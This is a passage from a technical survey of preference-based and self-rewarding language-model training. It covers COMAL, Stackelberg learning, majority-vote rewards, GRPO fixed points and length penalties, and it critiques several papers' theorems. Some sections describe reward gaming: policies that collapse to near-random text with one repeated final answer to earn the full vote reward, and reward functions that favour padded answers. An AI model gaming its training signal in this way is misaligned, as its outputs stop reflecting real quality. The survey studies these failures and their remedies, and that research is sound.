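The convergence theorem for COMAL also assumes an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. This is a strong assumption for a language model, although Liu and colleagues call it mild. All responses do equally well at such an equilibrium, so every text the model could write, including gibberish, would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The assumption also fails whenever one response beats all the others. Convergence may not require it in practice. For example, when annotators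 prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, B has zero probability at equilibrium, but each outer round still multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, so the policy converges to A.

Liu and colleagues also allow approximate solutions of each inner game, but the permitted error is tiny. If the rarest response in the equilibrium has a probability of 1 per cent, the error in the first round must be below $10^{-170}$, which is far smaller than sampled training can achieve.

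#### Experiments

Liu and colleagues simulated the same cycle with one of the three majorities reduced from 90 to 80 per cent, which moves the equilibrium to 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Three existing methods that retrain on fresh comparisons each round (iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO) cycled. INPO, a form of mirror descent with a fixed reference policy, settled at the regularised equilibrium, which other policies could beat. COMAL, which replaced its reference policy every 25 updates, converged to the true equilibrium over 5,000 updates.

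They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations on instructions from UltraFeedback, with COMAL replacing its reference policy every six iterations. An equal mixture of two reward models supplied the preferences and also evaluated the final policies.

| COMAL's win rate against | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO, one iteration | 78.6% | 79.5% |
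| iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.3% | 56.9% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The Qwen comparison is cleaner because all methods used the same constant penalty. On Llama, iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply in the seventh iteration. COMAL avoided this partly because Liu and colleagues raised its penalty fiftyfold after the sixth, while its competitors kept a constant penalty throughout each run.

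Neither comparison tests cyclic preferences, because this judge cannot produce them. If two responses differ by $d_1$ under one reward model and $d_2$ under the other, the judge prefers the first response with probability $\tfrac12\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\sigma(d_2)$. This is above one half exactly when $d_1 + d_2$ is positive. The majority preference therefore ranks all responses by the sum of their rewards, and the equilibrium always gives the response with the highest sum. COMAL may have optimised this objective better than its competitors, but the objective can also be optimised without a game, by maximising the summed reward directly.

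A smaller experiment with Qwen2-1.5B used a pairwise preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences. COMAL's best checkpoint won 51.3 per cent of comparisons against INPO's best and 55.9 per cent against iterative IPO's. After 42 iterations, COMAL's last checkpoint beat the last checkpoint of the same INPO run 56.8 per cent of the time. COMAL's clearest benefit was therefore that it deteriorated less.

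Beating a few rivals also does not show that a policy is an equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy must win at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. A more direct test would train a new policy specifically to beat the final one and measure how far its win rate rises above 50 per cent.

### Letting one policy see the other's response

In the preference game, both players choose without seeing the other's response. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has them move in sequence instead. A leader policy writes a response $y$, and a follower policy reads it and writes a response $y'$ intended to beat it. The leader tries to write responses that remain hard to beat. Both players are policies, unlike in the game between a policy and its reward model.

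Letting the follower see $y$ removes the circularity, at least in theory. For each $y$, the follower faces an ordinary optimisation problem with the fixed reward $P(y' \succ y)$, whose solution doesn't depend on how often the leader gives $y$. Once the follower's best replies are known, each of the leader's responses also has a fixed value. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if both players' objectives include a KL penalty and the leader's reference policy gives every response positive probability. Without penalties, the leader never needs to randomise.

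The leader's solution can be quite different from the Nash equilibrium. In the cycle where A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time but C beats A only 80 per cent, the leader always gives A, because B and C each have an opponent that beats them more often than C beats A. A policy that always gives C would still beat the leader 80 per cent of the time. The leader's response is the least exploitable single answer, but it isn't guaranteed to win half its comparisons.

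The follower is more useful when a person can ask for another answer. Suppose three equally large groups of users have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. With two independent samples from the Nash equilibrium, a user sees their favourite response 56 per cent of the time, and with three samples 70 per cent. If the follower writes each later response in reply to the one before, these figures rise to 67 and 100 per cent, because it moves through the cycle of majority preferences and the first three responses are all different.

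In practice, Pásztor and colleagues train one network in both roles, with a prompt that tells it which to play. Because the follower changes during training, they let it learn faster than the leader, so that the leader faces nearly optimal replies. The method has only an average-iterate guarantee. Starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, their leader tied with Nash-MD, scoring 50.3 per cent under the preference model used for training. The follower scored 60.5 per cent against the leader's responses and 59.4 per cent against Nash-MD's, but using it requires generating a second response. A second attempt alone does not explain the gain, since the Nash-MD policy scored only 49.3 per cent when asked to improve on its own answers.

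### What winning half the comparisons guarantees

An equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons according to a particular preference function. In Nash learning from human feedback, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, developers first fit that function to recorded comparisons and then search for its equilibrium. The function's errors therefore stay fixed throughout the search.

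If the learned function is wrong by at most $e$ on every pair of responses, its equilibrium wins at least $\tfrac12 - e$ of its comparisons under the true preferences. Small errors therefore do little harm. An error that changes a majority from 51 to 49 per cent may switch the equilibrium to a different response, but people choose the two responses almost equally often.

The guarantee is much weaker when the learned function makes a large error on an unusual kind of response. Suppose it predicts that a padded answer beats every alternative 55 per cent of the time, but people prefer the alternatives 80 per cent of the time. The unpenalised equilibrium policy always gives the padded answer and so loses four comparisons in five. Stopping early would give a better result than finding the equilibrium exactly. This is overoptimisation again, with a win rate in place of a reward. A KL penalty reduces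 the damage by keeping the policy away from this equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues point out that developers could keep the preference model from round to round and add new comparisons, but its errors depend on which comparisons it was trained on. Collecting more comparisons from the new policy can correct the error about padded answers, but refitting the preference model changes the evaluator, as in iterated RLHF.

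Even a perfect preference function measures how many people prefer a response, but not how strongly. If 51 per cent of people slightly prefer one answer and 49 per cent find it useless, it still wins. Munos and colleagues show that maximising the average reward and maximising the win rate can favour different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. They take the first section's example, with rewards of 0, log 2 and log 9, and require the policy to give the worst response twice as often as the best. The highest average reward under that constraint is 0.73, which the policy reaches by giving the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third. Always giving the middle response has an average reward of 0.69 but wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons against that policy.

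The results look less favourable on scores from outside the training signal than on win rates. When GPT-4 judged the Qwen2.5-7B policies, COMAL scored lower than iterative IPO on both AlpacaEval (42.2 to 42.9) and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests (63.0 to 64.5). On Llama, COMAL scored higher on AlpacaEval (53.5 to 50.6) but lower on Arena-Hard (41.3 to 43.8). Pásztor and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter follower scored higher than the leader on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (44.6 per cent to 35.0 per cent), but it complied less often with checkable instructions, such as a required format (61.9 per cent to 71.7 per cent).

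## Policies that judge their own outputs

A preference model that stays the same during training also keeps the same errors. In *self-rewarding* training, the policy is also the judge, so a single update can change the responses, the verdicts on them and the errors in those verdicts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method. Each round has three steps:

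1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The same network, prompted to act as a judge, scores the responses.
3. Developers pair higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones and train the network on the pairs.

For the last step, Yuan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the pairs without a separate reward model. After three rounds, their version of Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which showed that the loop could improve a model for at least a few rounds. The model also became a better judge. That was the purpose of the design, since a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the policy.

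The method needs a judge that can distinguish good responses from bad ones. *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Mistral-7B, a model one tenth the size of the original. The model gave about 80 per cent of its own responses 4 points out of 5. If the scores were independent, two responses to the same prompt would tie at least 64 per cent of the time, leaving no preference pair to train on.

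Xu and colleagues skip the step in which the policy judges its own outputs. They ask the policy for one response that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves a lower score, and label the first as better. The lower score rises from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so the pairs become harder to tell apart. The method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their proof that the labels are right assumes that the scores the policy associates with a response centre on its true quality. If the policy associates high scores with padding, it will pad the response meant to deserve a 10, and training will reinforce the padding.

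Another refinement has the model evaluate its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this *meta-judge* step and notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics. A meta-judge can catch careless judgements, but it uses the same weights as the judge, so it may have the same systematic errors.

### When the reward is the policy's own probability

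Written verdicts are hard to analyse, so theoretical work often replaces them with the log-probability that the policy assigns to its own response:

$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y).$$

If the current policy also serves as the reference in each round, the KL-regularised step gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\log \pi_t(y)/\beta\big) = \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and normalises them. A policy that gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent moves to 69 and 31, then to 84 and 16, then to 96 and 4. The update does not depend on which answer is right.

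Each round doubles the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, whereas with a constant reward it grows by the same amount every round. A larger $\beta$ slows the process without changing where it ends. With $\beta = 10$, the same policy takes 22 rounds instead of three to reach 96 per cent.

The fixed points are the policies that give equal probability to every answer in some set and zero to all others. Only those with a single answer are stable. An answer can end up with all the probability without starting with a majority. For example, starting probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent become 46, 36 and 18 after one round and eventually converge to 100, 0 and 0.

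With a fixed reference policy, the loop can stop earlier. The update is then $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\pi_t^{1/\beta}$, which shrinks differences in log-odds by a factor of $\beta$ each round. If $\beta$ is above 1, every start that gives all answers some probability leads to

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta-1)}.$$

If the reference gives two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the policy settles at 69 and 31 per cent with $\beta = 2$, and at 99 and 1 per cent with $\beta = 1.1$. At $\beta = 1$ or below, a policy that starts at the reference again converges to a single answer.

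This reward applies to whole responses, and the most probable response may not contain the most probable answer. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, split equally among six wordings, and the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, always in the same wording. A vote on the final answers would choose the right one. But with this reward, $\beta = 1$ and the reference replaced each round, the right answer's probability falls to 27 per cent after one round and 2 per cent after two.

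Length also matters because every additional token lowers the probability of a response. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.85 each is more probable than one of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, although the policy was more confident at every step of the longer one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists several rewards that developers use in practice, all of which reward the policy for being confident. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check against a known answer, and the unsupervised kind has no known answers. One of the listed rewards divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Another, *self-certainty*, measures how far the policy's predictions for the next token are, on average, from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

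### A convergence theorem about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* studies the loop with the log-probability reward when each round has only $n$ sampled pairs. Its central quantity is the *policy condition number*,

$$\chi_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's most probable response to prompt $x$. The condition number is 1 if the policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, and it equals $M$ if the policy chooses uniformly among $M$ responses. For long texts it can be enormous. If the most probable response to every prompt has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, $\chi_t$ is about 37,600.

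The paper begins with a limit on what one round can achieve. It counts a prompt as a failure if the new policy gives its most probable response a probability of one half or less, because *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at each step, can then miss that response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, A has two equally likely continuations, and B has only one. The most probable response begins with B and has probability 0.45, but greedy decoding starts with A.

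If the algorithm searches a set $\Pi$ of possible policies, then for some hard problem the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\chi_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. In the hard problem, most prompts carry no information. For each of the others, one response is about twice as likely as each of its many competitors, so the algorithm needs many samples to find it.

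This theorem cannot be right as stated. An algorithm that ignores its data and returns a policy that always gives the same answer never fails, because that policy gives its own most likely response a probability of 1. The proof in the appendix uses a different definition of failure, in which the new policy fails if it gives the *initial* policy's most likely response a probability of one half or less. The argument makes sense with that definition, and it shows that a small sample may not reveal which response is most likely under the initial policy.

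For $T$ rounds, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own favourite a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Omitting constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{g\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\chi_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

The margin $g$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the next most probable response, over all prompts and rounds. The *minimum confidence* $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives its favourite on any prompt in any round. The term with $\chi_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the paper concludes that iteration overcomes a poor start.

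This conclusion does not follow, because the minimum confidence covers every round, including the starting policy. That policy gives its favourite a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, so $\chi_0$ is at most $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to make the starting policy's influence negligible is proportional to $\log(c\chi_0)$, which is zero or negative because $c\chi_0$ is at most 1.

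A poor start still affects the bound through $c$. In the example with 100 tokens, $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least 194. With $g = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, unless each round has about 3.8 million samples. More rounds do not reduce this requirement.

The appendix does not resolve the difficulty. It derives the recursive upper bound $\chi_t \le 1 + 1/c + K\sqrt{\chi_{t-1}}$ and proves that this recursion is a contraction for values above its fixed point. But the fixed point is larger than $1 + 1/c$, while every $\chi_t$ is at most $1/c$ by definition, so the contraction applies only to values the condition number can never take.

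An earlier line of the same proof contains a more useful inequality,

$$\chi_1 \le 1 + \frac{A}{c} + A\ln\frac{(1-c)(1-A)}{Ac},$$

where $A$ is an error term that shrinks as $n$ grows. With $c = 0.01$ and $A = 0.001$, it limits the condition number to 1.11. The proof then replaces this inequality with a looser one that gives about 101, although the condition number could not exceed 100 anyway. A better theorem may be possible from the sharper inequality, but it would credit much of the improvement to having enough samples in a single round.

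The paper also uses $\beta$ in two ways. The objective multiplies the KL penalty by $1/\beta$, while the loss and the proofs use $\beta$ itself as the penalty's weight. The theorem requires $\beta$ to be at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.01 for 10,000 samples. At that value, one exact round under the proofs' convention raises probabilities to the power 101, which moves a 60/40 split almost entirely to the more common answer. Under the objective's convention, the power is 1.01 and the split becomes 60.1/39.9.

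Even a corrected version would prove only that the policy becomes confident. The loop includes no human preferences, and the theorems define the "optimal" response as the one to which the policy assigns the highest probability, so a policy that answers every question with "seven" satisfies the final guarantee.

### When sharpening helps

*Sharpening* means concentrating probability on responses that the policy already favours. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* credits Huang and colleagues (2025) with proposing it as an explanation of self-improvement, in a theory that covers a single round of training. Work by He and colleagues extends the idea to a family of rewards based on confidence or on agreement among samples. They conclude that sharpening works when the policy's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it does not.

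Sharpening improves accuracy when the share of questions on which the policy's more common answer is right exceeds its initial average accuracy. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer, and sharpening makes the policy always give its more common one. If the policy is initially right 60 per cent of the time on 70 of 100 questions and 45 per cent of the time on the other 30, sharpening raises its average accuracy from 55.5 to 70 per cent. If the two groups of questions swap sizes, sharpening lowers accuracy from 49.5 to 30 per cent.

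Sharpening can eliminate correct answers to some questions even when it raises average accuracy. If a policy answers a question correctly 45 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, ten attempts almost always include the right answer, and an outside check could pick it out. After complete sharpening, all ten attempts would be wrong.

If each question evolved separately, training would also add little to what sampling can already do. Developers can draw many answers from the original policy and choose the most common one by vote. Sharpening would save computation by making a single answer as good as the vote, but it could not make the vote more accurate. If the vote does become more accurate after training, what the policy learns on one question must change its answers to others.

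### Training on majority votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a vote among a policy's own answers as its reward. The policy writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. After an update, the updated policy's answers determine the rewards on new problems in the same way.

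Like other evaluators with a threshold, a majority vote has no finite $\kappa$. With a fixed reference policy and exact training, an answer with the majority keeps it if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{1/\beta} > \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y') \quad \text{for every other answer } y'.$$

Shafayat and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, which makes the factor $e^{1000}$. In this ideal setting, almost any answer that won a vote could become permanent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for training without the exact solution. Gradient ascent on this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

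Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and measured accuracy on three others, all from mathematics competitions. With each training set, the policy's peak accuracy was about twice that of the original model. When trained on MATH or past AIME problems, the policy peaked at about the same accuracy as when it was rewarded using true answers. When trained on the harder DAPO set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75 per cent of the final accuracy achieved with true answers.

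On DAPO, training with the vote as the reward raised accuracy for 400 to 600 steps, after which accuracy fell sharply. Training with true answers continued to improve the policy. When accuracy fell, the reward from the vote jumped, as did the KL divergence from the original model. After this collapse, the policy wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on MATH also led to collapse when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

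Sharpening each question separately cannot explain this. If each favourite answer just became permanent, accuracy would level off at the share of questions whose favourite is right. But the same weights produce the answers to all questions, and giving the same answer to every question earns the full reward on each one. Shafayat and colleagues argue that on hard problems this is easier to learn than real solutions.

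Later studies found the same rise and fall with other rewards and models. He et al. report it for every reward they tested that was based on the policy's own confidence or on agreement among its outputs. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's initial abilities than on the details of the training method. They propose using the training step at which the collapse happens to quickly estimate how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

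In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training with majority voting as the reward stayed stable only for a mathematics-specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on mathematics. With the same model and training domain, using self-certainty as the reward led to collapse after about 200 steps. The general-purpose model of the same size failed under both rewards when trained on science questions.

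The damage from a collapse may depend on the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested policies before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. Policies rewarded for confidence or low entropy also got worse at programming tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while performance on these tests stayed about the same with majority voting. The paper suggests that the policy trained with majority voting had mainly learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box, while its reasoning stayed largely intact. But a collapse under majority voting can go further, since Shafayat and colleagues found that it produced near-random text.

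### Why wrong votes can still improve a policy

Before the collapse, shared weights can be an advantage. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base once on majority votes and once on true answers, with the same 256 problems at each step. They tested both policies on MATH-500, 500 problems kept out of training. By step 20, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7 to only 77.2 per cent with training on majority votes, compared with 84.5 per cent with training on true answers.

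Sharpening would therefore produce most, but not all, of the gain from voting. Among the 134 hardest test problems, the original model's most common answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would explain. The policy never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on other problems.

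Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the update from a whole batch of problems. A problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the policy's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore have little effect unless many of them push the weights in the same direction.

To see why, suppose that each of $B$ problems contributes a gradient of the same length and that the gradients from true labels have an average cosine of $u$ with one another. The squared length of their sum is proportional to $B + B(B-1)u$. Suppose also that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and that each wrong label adds an error of the same length, in a direction unrelated to the other errors and to the true update. The squared length of the summed errors is then proportional to $\varepsilon B$, so relative to the true update the error has length

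$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(B-1)u}} .$$

Wilson and colleagues measured $u$ at about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. With 30 per cent wrong labels, the relative error is 0.55 for a batch of one problem, 0.21 for 256 and 0.07 for 2,560. If the errors shared a direction as strongly as the true gradients do, the relative error would not fall below 0.30 at any batch size.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training, by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. The table shows the estimated cosine similarity between each reward's expected update and the one from true labels. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

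| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, a fifth flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, a fifth flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty as the reward | not applicable | 0.90 |

Flipping labels by length rewarded short wrong answers and penalised long right ones on every problem, so the errors added up. Rewards for confidence also consistently favour one kind of response, which may be one reason training on them tends to collapse sooner. On two Llama models, the cosine for self-certainty was only 0.76 to 0.79, even after a correction for length.

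The same reasoning suggests how a run that starts well could later collapse. Errors cancel only while the wrong answers to different problems are unrelated. If the policy begins to give the same answer to many problems, the wrong labels all reinforce that answer, and a larger batch no longer helps. Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run that far, but over nine steps they found that the errors from successive updates were not quite independent. The average cosine between errors was 0.03, compared with 0.40 between updates from true labels, and the accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk.

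They trained a single model, with two short runs per reward. They note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Since Shafayat and colleagues also trained a Qwen model, some of the early gains in both experiments may not have come from the information in the votes.

### Delaying or preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and knowing the true answers to 1 per cent of the training problems was enough to find that step. The policy still trains only on its own votes, but developers need some outside information to know when to stop.

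Another experiment took all the votes from the original model and kept those labels throughout training. This removes the feedback loop, because the reward no longer depends on the policy being trained and an answer cannot gain votes by becoming more common. Training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as the best point in the run where the votes changed. However, if the original model's majority answer to a question is wrong, the label stays wrong.

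Wilson and colleagues' results are less favourable to fixed labels. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as the current policy's votes, but the update they produced contained much less of the update from true labels. The two results are compatible, because Wilson and colleagues compared updates at particular points in training, while Shafayat and colleagues compared accuracy over long runs. The policy may learn more per step from its current votes until they start to reinforce a shared error.

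Easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO problems on which the original model's answers agreed most, which they could select without knowing the true answers. Training on these for three passes did not cause collapse and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with true answers. Agreement is a good guide to correctness on such problems, so the policy can earn the reward by solving them. The selection would not help with a widespread misconception, because the model's answers agree there too.

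Training on a very small set of problems is stable for a different reason. Shafayat and colleagues trained a policy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and on nearly every problem its repeated attempts soon gave the same answer. Their algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so when all the answers agree, every reward equals the average and the updates stop. On a large set, new problems keep producing disagreement, so the updates continue. They report that training on small sets avoids collapse even when the model's most common initial answer to every problem is wrong, so a policy that reaches this fixed point may not have learned any right answers.

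When a policy judges its own responses to open-ended prompts, there may be no final answers to vote on. CREAM, a 2025 variant of self-rewarding training, instead adds regularisation that makes rewards more consistent between rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes the result as more robust preference data. This should help when verdicts are noisy. A judge like Mistral-7B, which gives most responses the same score, may change the order of two similar responses between rounds for no good reason, and a method that favours consistency can give such pairs less influence.

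Checking for consistency between rounds does not detect a stable bias. With the log-probability reward, each exact update raises all probabilities to the same power, which preserves their order. Successive policies therefore always agree on which response is better, even as the probability of a wrong answer rises from 60 to 96 per cent.

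## Standards that change with the policy's ability

Developers sometimes tie rewards to the policy's measured ability. They may give a larger reward for a right answer to a problem that the policy rarely solves, or start penalizing length once the policy no longer needs long answers. The training state is then the policy's success rate, and in simple cases the loop reduces to a map from one success rate to the next.

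### GRPO and the policy's own success rate

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, draws a group of answers to each problem and standardises their rewards: it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy solves the problem with probability $p$. In a large group the average is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the standardised rewards are

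$$\text{right: } \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

When the policy solves the problem 10 per cent of the time, a right answer scores 3 and a wrong one scores −0.33. When it solves the problem 90 per cent of the time, a right answer scores 0.33 and a wrong one scores −3.

The gap between the two rewards is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The KL-regularised step multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by the exponential of this gap over $\beta$. Taking logarithms, with $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives

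$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \mathrm{logit}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}} .$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives this recurrence for exact training with a fixed reference policy, without the clipping that GRPO normally uses to limit each update. With $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 2$, the success rate goes from 20 per cent to 46.6, then to 40.5, and settles near 41. Subtracting the average has no effect on this result, because it shifts every reward for the problem equally. Only the division by the standard deviation makes the reward depend on the policy. Without that division, the success rate would rise to 29 per cent in the first round and stay there.

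Mroueh proves that a fixed point exists once a small constant is added to $p(1-p)$ to keep the gap finite at 0 and 1. It need not be unique. In the example, a policy that already solved the problem more than about 99.4 per cent of the time would move towards 100 per cent instead of 41, because its rare failures would carry such a large penalty. Ignoring the small constant, a fixed point $p^*$ attracts nearby policies if

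$$\beta > \frac{|2p^*-1|}{2\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}} .$$

At 41 per cent the right-hand side is 0.19, well below the $\beta$ of 2.

Every fixed point has a higher success rate than the reference policy. The gap is always at least 2, so each round's odds of success are at least $e^{2/\beta}$ times the reference policy's odds, even if the loop never settles.

A loop can fail to settle when the reference policy almost never succeeds. Mroueh reports divergence for $\beta = 5$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.001$. When the recurrence is iterated with these values, the success rate jumps from 0.1 to 36 per cent, falls to 0.15, and eventually alternates between roughly 0.2 and 6 per cent. The normalized reward for a rare success is so large that the policy overshoots. The gap between the normalized rewards for success and failure then shrinks, and the penalty pulls the policy back towards its reference.

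Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.1$. Over one pass through the training data, average success on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. Success rates quickly reached 100 per cent on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely changed on those the original model never solved. The average distance from the predicted fixed points fell and then levelled off.

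These patterns resemble the theory's predictions, but the numbers don't match closely. With $\beta = 0.1$, an exact round multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Any question that the original model solved even once in 50 attempts should therefore reach almost 100 per cent after one round. At this $\beta$, the recurrence can keep oscillating only if the reference policy succeeds less than about twice in a billion attempts, so the oscillations in the experiment more likely came from sampling noise and incomplete optimisation. A further theorem shows that approximate training ends near the fixed point if the errors add up to a small total, but an unstable loop would amplify them.

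### When the preferred answer changes

GRPO changes how much a right answer is worth, but it never scores a wrong answer above a right one. Other rules reverse the ranking of two answers once the policy is good enough. Suppose training rewards accuracy until the policy solves 80 per cent of its problems and then rewards brevity. If accuracy gains 5 percentage points a round below the threshold and loses 5 at or above it, a policy that starts at 60 per cent climbs to 80 and then alternates between 75 and 80 forever. No success rate is a fixed point of this rule. Smaller steps narrow the cycle but do not remove it. With steps of 1 point, the policy alternates between 79 and 80.

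A gradual switch can remove the cycle. Let the weight on brevity be $w = \sigma(s(p-0.8))$, where $s$ is the steepness of the switch, and let accuracy change by

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.05\,(1-2w_t) .$$

The two pressures now balance at 80 per cent. Near that point, each round multiplies the deviation by $1 - 0.025\,s$, so the policy settles there if $s$ is below 80. With $s = 160$, it alternates between 77.6 and 82.4 per cent. At $s = 80$, the weight on brevity rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent, a range equal to one step. If the switch is much narrower than the policy's steps, the policy jumps over it, as it would a threshold.

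The best threshold also depends on the task. For coding agents, *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) found that a capability threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 gave a good balance between tasks solved and tokens used.

### Length penalties that follow accuracy

Most practical rules of this kind concern length. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens even for "What is 2 + 3?" A fixed penalty per token is hard to set because one that is too small changes little and one that is too large makes the policy stop reasoning.

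Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, charge more for length on problems that the policy solves more often. If an answer has $N$ tokens and a share $\hat p$ of the $K$ sampled answers are right, the reward is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - c\,N\max(\hat p,\, 1/K) .$$

The penalty is larger for easy problems in both the formula and the explanation, although the abstract describes it as scaling inversely with the solve rate. Training DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for 100 steps roughly halved its token use with little loss of accuracy. Before training, the model used 2.4 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, and afterwards it used 5.4 times as many.

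The length penalty was tiny. With $c = 10^{-7}$, 10,000 tokens reduced the reward by at most 0.001. It could still have a large effect because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, half with 2,000 tokens and half with 4,000. Their rewards differ by only 0.0002, but standardising turns this into +1 for the short answers and −1 for the long ones, for any positive $c$. If one of the eight were wrong, the difference in correctness would account for most of the standard deviation, and the effect of length would be over 3,000 times smaller.

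In effect, GRPO turns a smooth length penalty into one that switches on when the whole group succeeds. Because answers are sampled at random, this happens gradually as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 80 per cent of the time gets all eight answers right about 17 per cent of the time, and one that solves it 95 per cent of the time does so about 66 per cent of the time. But standardising also gives length its full effect when all eight answers are wrong, which contradicts the aim of not penalising length on hard problems. An implementation would have to discard such groups to avoid this.

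*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on a general-purpose reasoning model, uses a milder version. It penalizes length only when a response is just below the maximum. It scales this penalty by the solve rate for correct answers and always applies it in full to wrong ones.

#### A penalty with a memory

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, adjust a single penalty coefficient for all problems. If $\mathrm{acc}_t$ is the policy's accuracy on the current batch and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference accuracy, the coefficient follows

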